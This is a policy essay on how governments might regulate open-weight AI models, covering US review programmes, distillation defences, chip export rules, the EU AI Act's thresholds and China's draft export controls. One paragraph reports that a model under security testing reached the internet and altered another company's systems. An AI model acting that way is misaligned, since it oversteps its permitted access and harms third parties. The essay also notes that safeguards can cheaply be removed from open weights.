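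David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". The worry is that safety rules could become too expensive for all but the largest companies to follow. The burden depends on which models the rules cover. A $200,000 test would add about 5% to the roughly $4 million computing cost of gpt-oss-120b, but it would cost twice as much as training a $100,000 university model. Limiting the rules to very capable models would avoid most of that problem.

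Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic would benefit if people had no free alternative to Claude. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from bodies such as AISI that sell neither chips nor models, though they don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

The letter opposed premature restrictions, and Amodei opposed a ban on open weights as a category. A government could respect both positions and still block a particular model that failed a good test. MacCarthy argues that compulsory tests have no force unless the government can ban models that fail them. The developer of a blocked closed model could improve its filters and try again, but the developer of an open model would have to change the weights and show that an attacker couldn't easily undo the change.

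### The federal review and its apparent gap

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary programme to review the safety of advanced models before release, but has published little about how it works. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the programme "apparently" excluded open-weight models, and he attributed the exclusion partly to the campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

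If MacCarthy is right, the programme treats similar models very differently. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing company had misconfigured its systems, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy finds it absurd that the decision to publish would exempt the newer model from review, when Meta could no longer correct it after publishing the weights.

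Reviewers could fine-tune an open model for harm before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A common defence of excluding open models from testing is that it is pointless because an attacker will remove their safeguards anyway, but this is a good objection only to testing them as released.

### What changed after August

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither put the Chinese developers on the Entity List nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Companies had taken their own measures. Anthropic limited access to Claude's reasoning, trained a system to detect bulk copying, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It reported that outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning as a result, but acknowledged that the measures also lost it revenue and disrupted some honest customers. Sacks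 suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government action.

Congress focused on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI (listed as Zhipu AI). Both were still proposals in mid-October.

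These bills may protect government data, but they would do little about misuse, because rules for the Pentagon's software suppliers wouldn't restrict criminals. The defence bill also covers models substantially derived from the banned ones, including by distillation. Depending on how the department reads "substantially", this might include an American model such as Inkling, which was trained partly on Kimi K2.5's output.

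In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule restricts sales to data centres run by third parties in countries under American arms embargoes, and requires licences for five more countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a limit on remote use of American chips and servers. The rule is close to the first of Amodei's three requests. It may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it can't affect copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

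### Where each kind of rule acts

Governments can act on the people who make a model, the sites that distribute it, the companies whose computers run it, or its movement across borders. Each approach misses something:

| Where the rule acts | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Require tests, or block a release | Foreign developers and earlier releases |
| Hosting sites | Remove a model, or check who downloads it | Private copies and file-sharing networks |
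| Cloud providers | Refuse to run a model or serve a customer | Models that run on home computers |
| Exports | Limit foreign access to weights or chips | Misuse at home and weights already public |

Only rules for developers can prevent a dangerous release altogether. In the United States, such rules may face a constitutional challenge because some lawyers regard publishing weights as a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

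Hosting sites can act after a release. Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place for identity checks and other access controls, because the developer no longer controls who uses the model. But the altered versions that users upload often lack the original restrictions on use. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, too many for people to inspect one by one.

Cloud providers become more important in dealing with misuse as models grow. The NTIA observed that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders can have some effect. Truth on the Market also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Such a company can notice a customer running thousands of attacks, but only if it monitors its customers, and many people choose open models to avoid being monitored.

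Gomes would go further and build some of the checks into the chips, so that large jobs run only after the hardware confirms which software is running. This could also cover private data centres. The proposal would need an international body to oversee it, protections for civil liberties, and a way to handle the millions of existing chips that lack the feature.

### The European exemption and its limit

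The EU's AI Act mainly regulates developers, and it partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, does not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. A licence like Llama's, which restricts some uses, would probably not qualify.

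The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of open models in this category must test them (including with simulated attacks), report serious incidents and protect their systems against intrusion, as developers of closed models must. Some of these duties are poorly suited to open models, because a developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of few incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore emphasises safeguards and documentation before release.

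A common approximation shows where the line falls:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The formula gives about 2 × 10²² operations for a Deep Ignorance model, which has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. That is below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The formula doesn't suit gpt-oss-120b, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if we assume each chip performed 400 trillion per second. gpt-oss-120b would therefore probably fall below the threshold for systemic risk, even though OpenAI studied its worst-case dangers closely.

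Computation is easy to measure but indicates danger only roughly. Gomes adds that removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that the person who does it would not acquire a developer's duties under the Act. This gap matters more for hobbyists who openly publish altered models than for someone planning a crime, who would ignore those duties anyway.

### China's draft export rules

Export rules work badly for weights that anyone can download. To control who receives a model, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads it, which Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration later dropped, covered the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

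China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and applies when a company deploys a restricted model on computers abroad. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and other online services. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence, and technology that is already public would be exempt. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the highest-ranked models and the most advanced agents.

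Some of China's proposed export controls are aimed at misuse. The commerce ministry cited the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. It is unclear how officials would apply these rules to a general model that can do both, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

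The draft treats transferring a model as more serious than providing online access to it. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a provider can still monitor an online service. The American order of June 2026 did the opposite by stopping foreigners from using models that never left Anthropic's control.

Companies had to register certain transfers from the day China published the draft rules. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October post by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the month the public consultation closed. So far Beijing seems to be supervising open releases without stopping them.

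The final rules could also affect the American debate. A main objection to restricting American releases is that Chinese developers would fill the gap. If Beijing began to hold back its best models, that objection would weaken, and an agreement between the two countries would be more plausible. If Beijing keeps approving their release, any American restriction will have to work even though people can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best closed ones.
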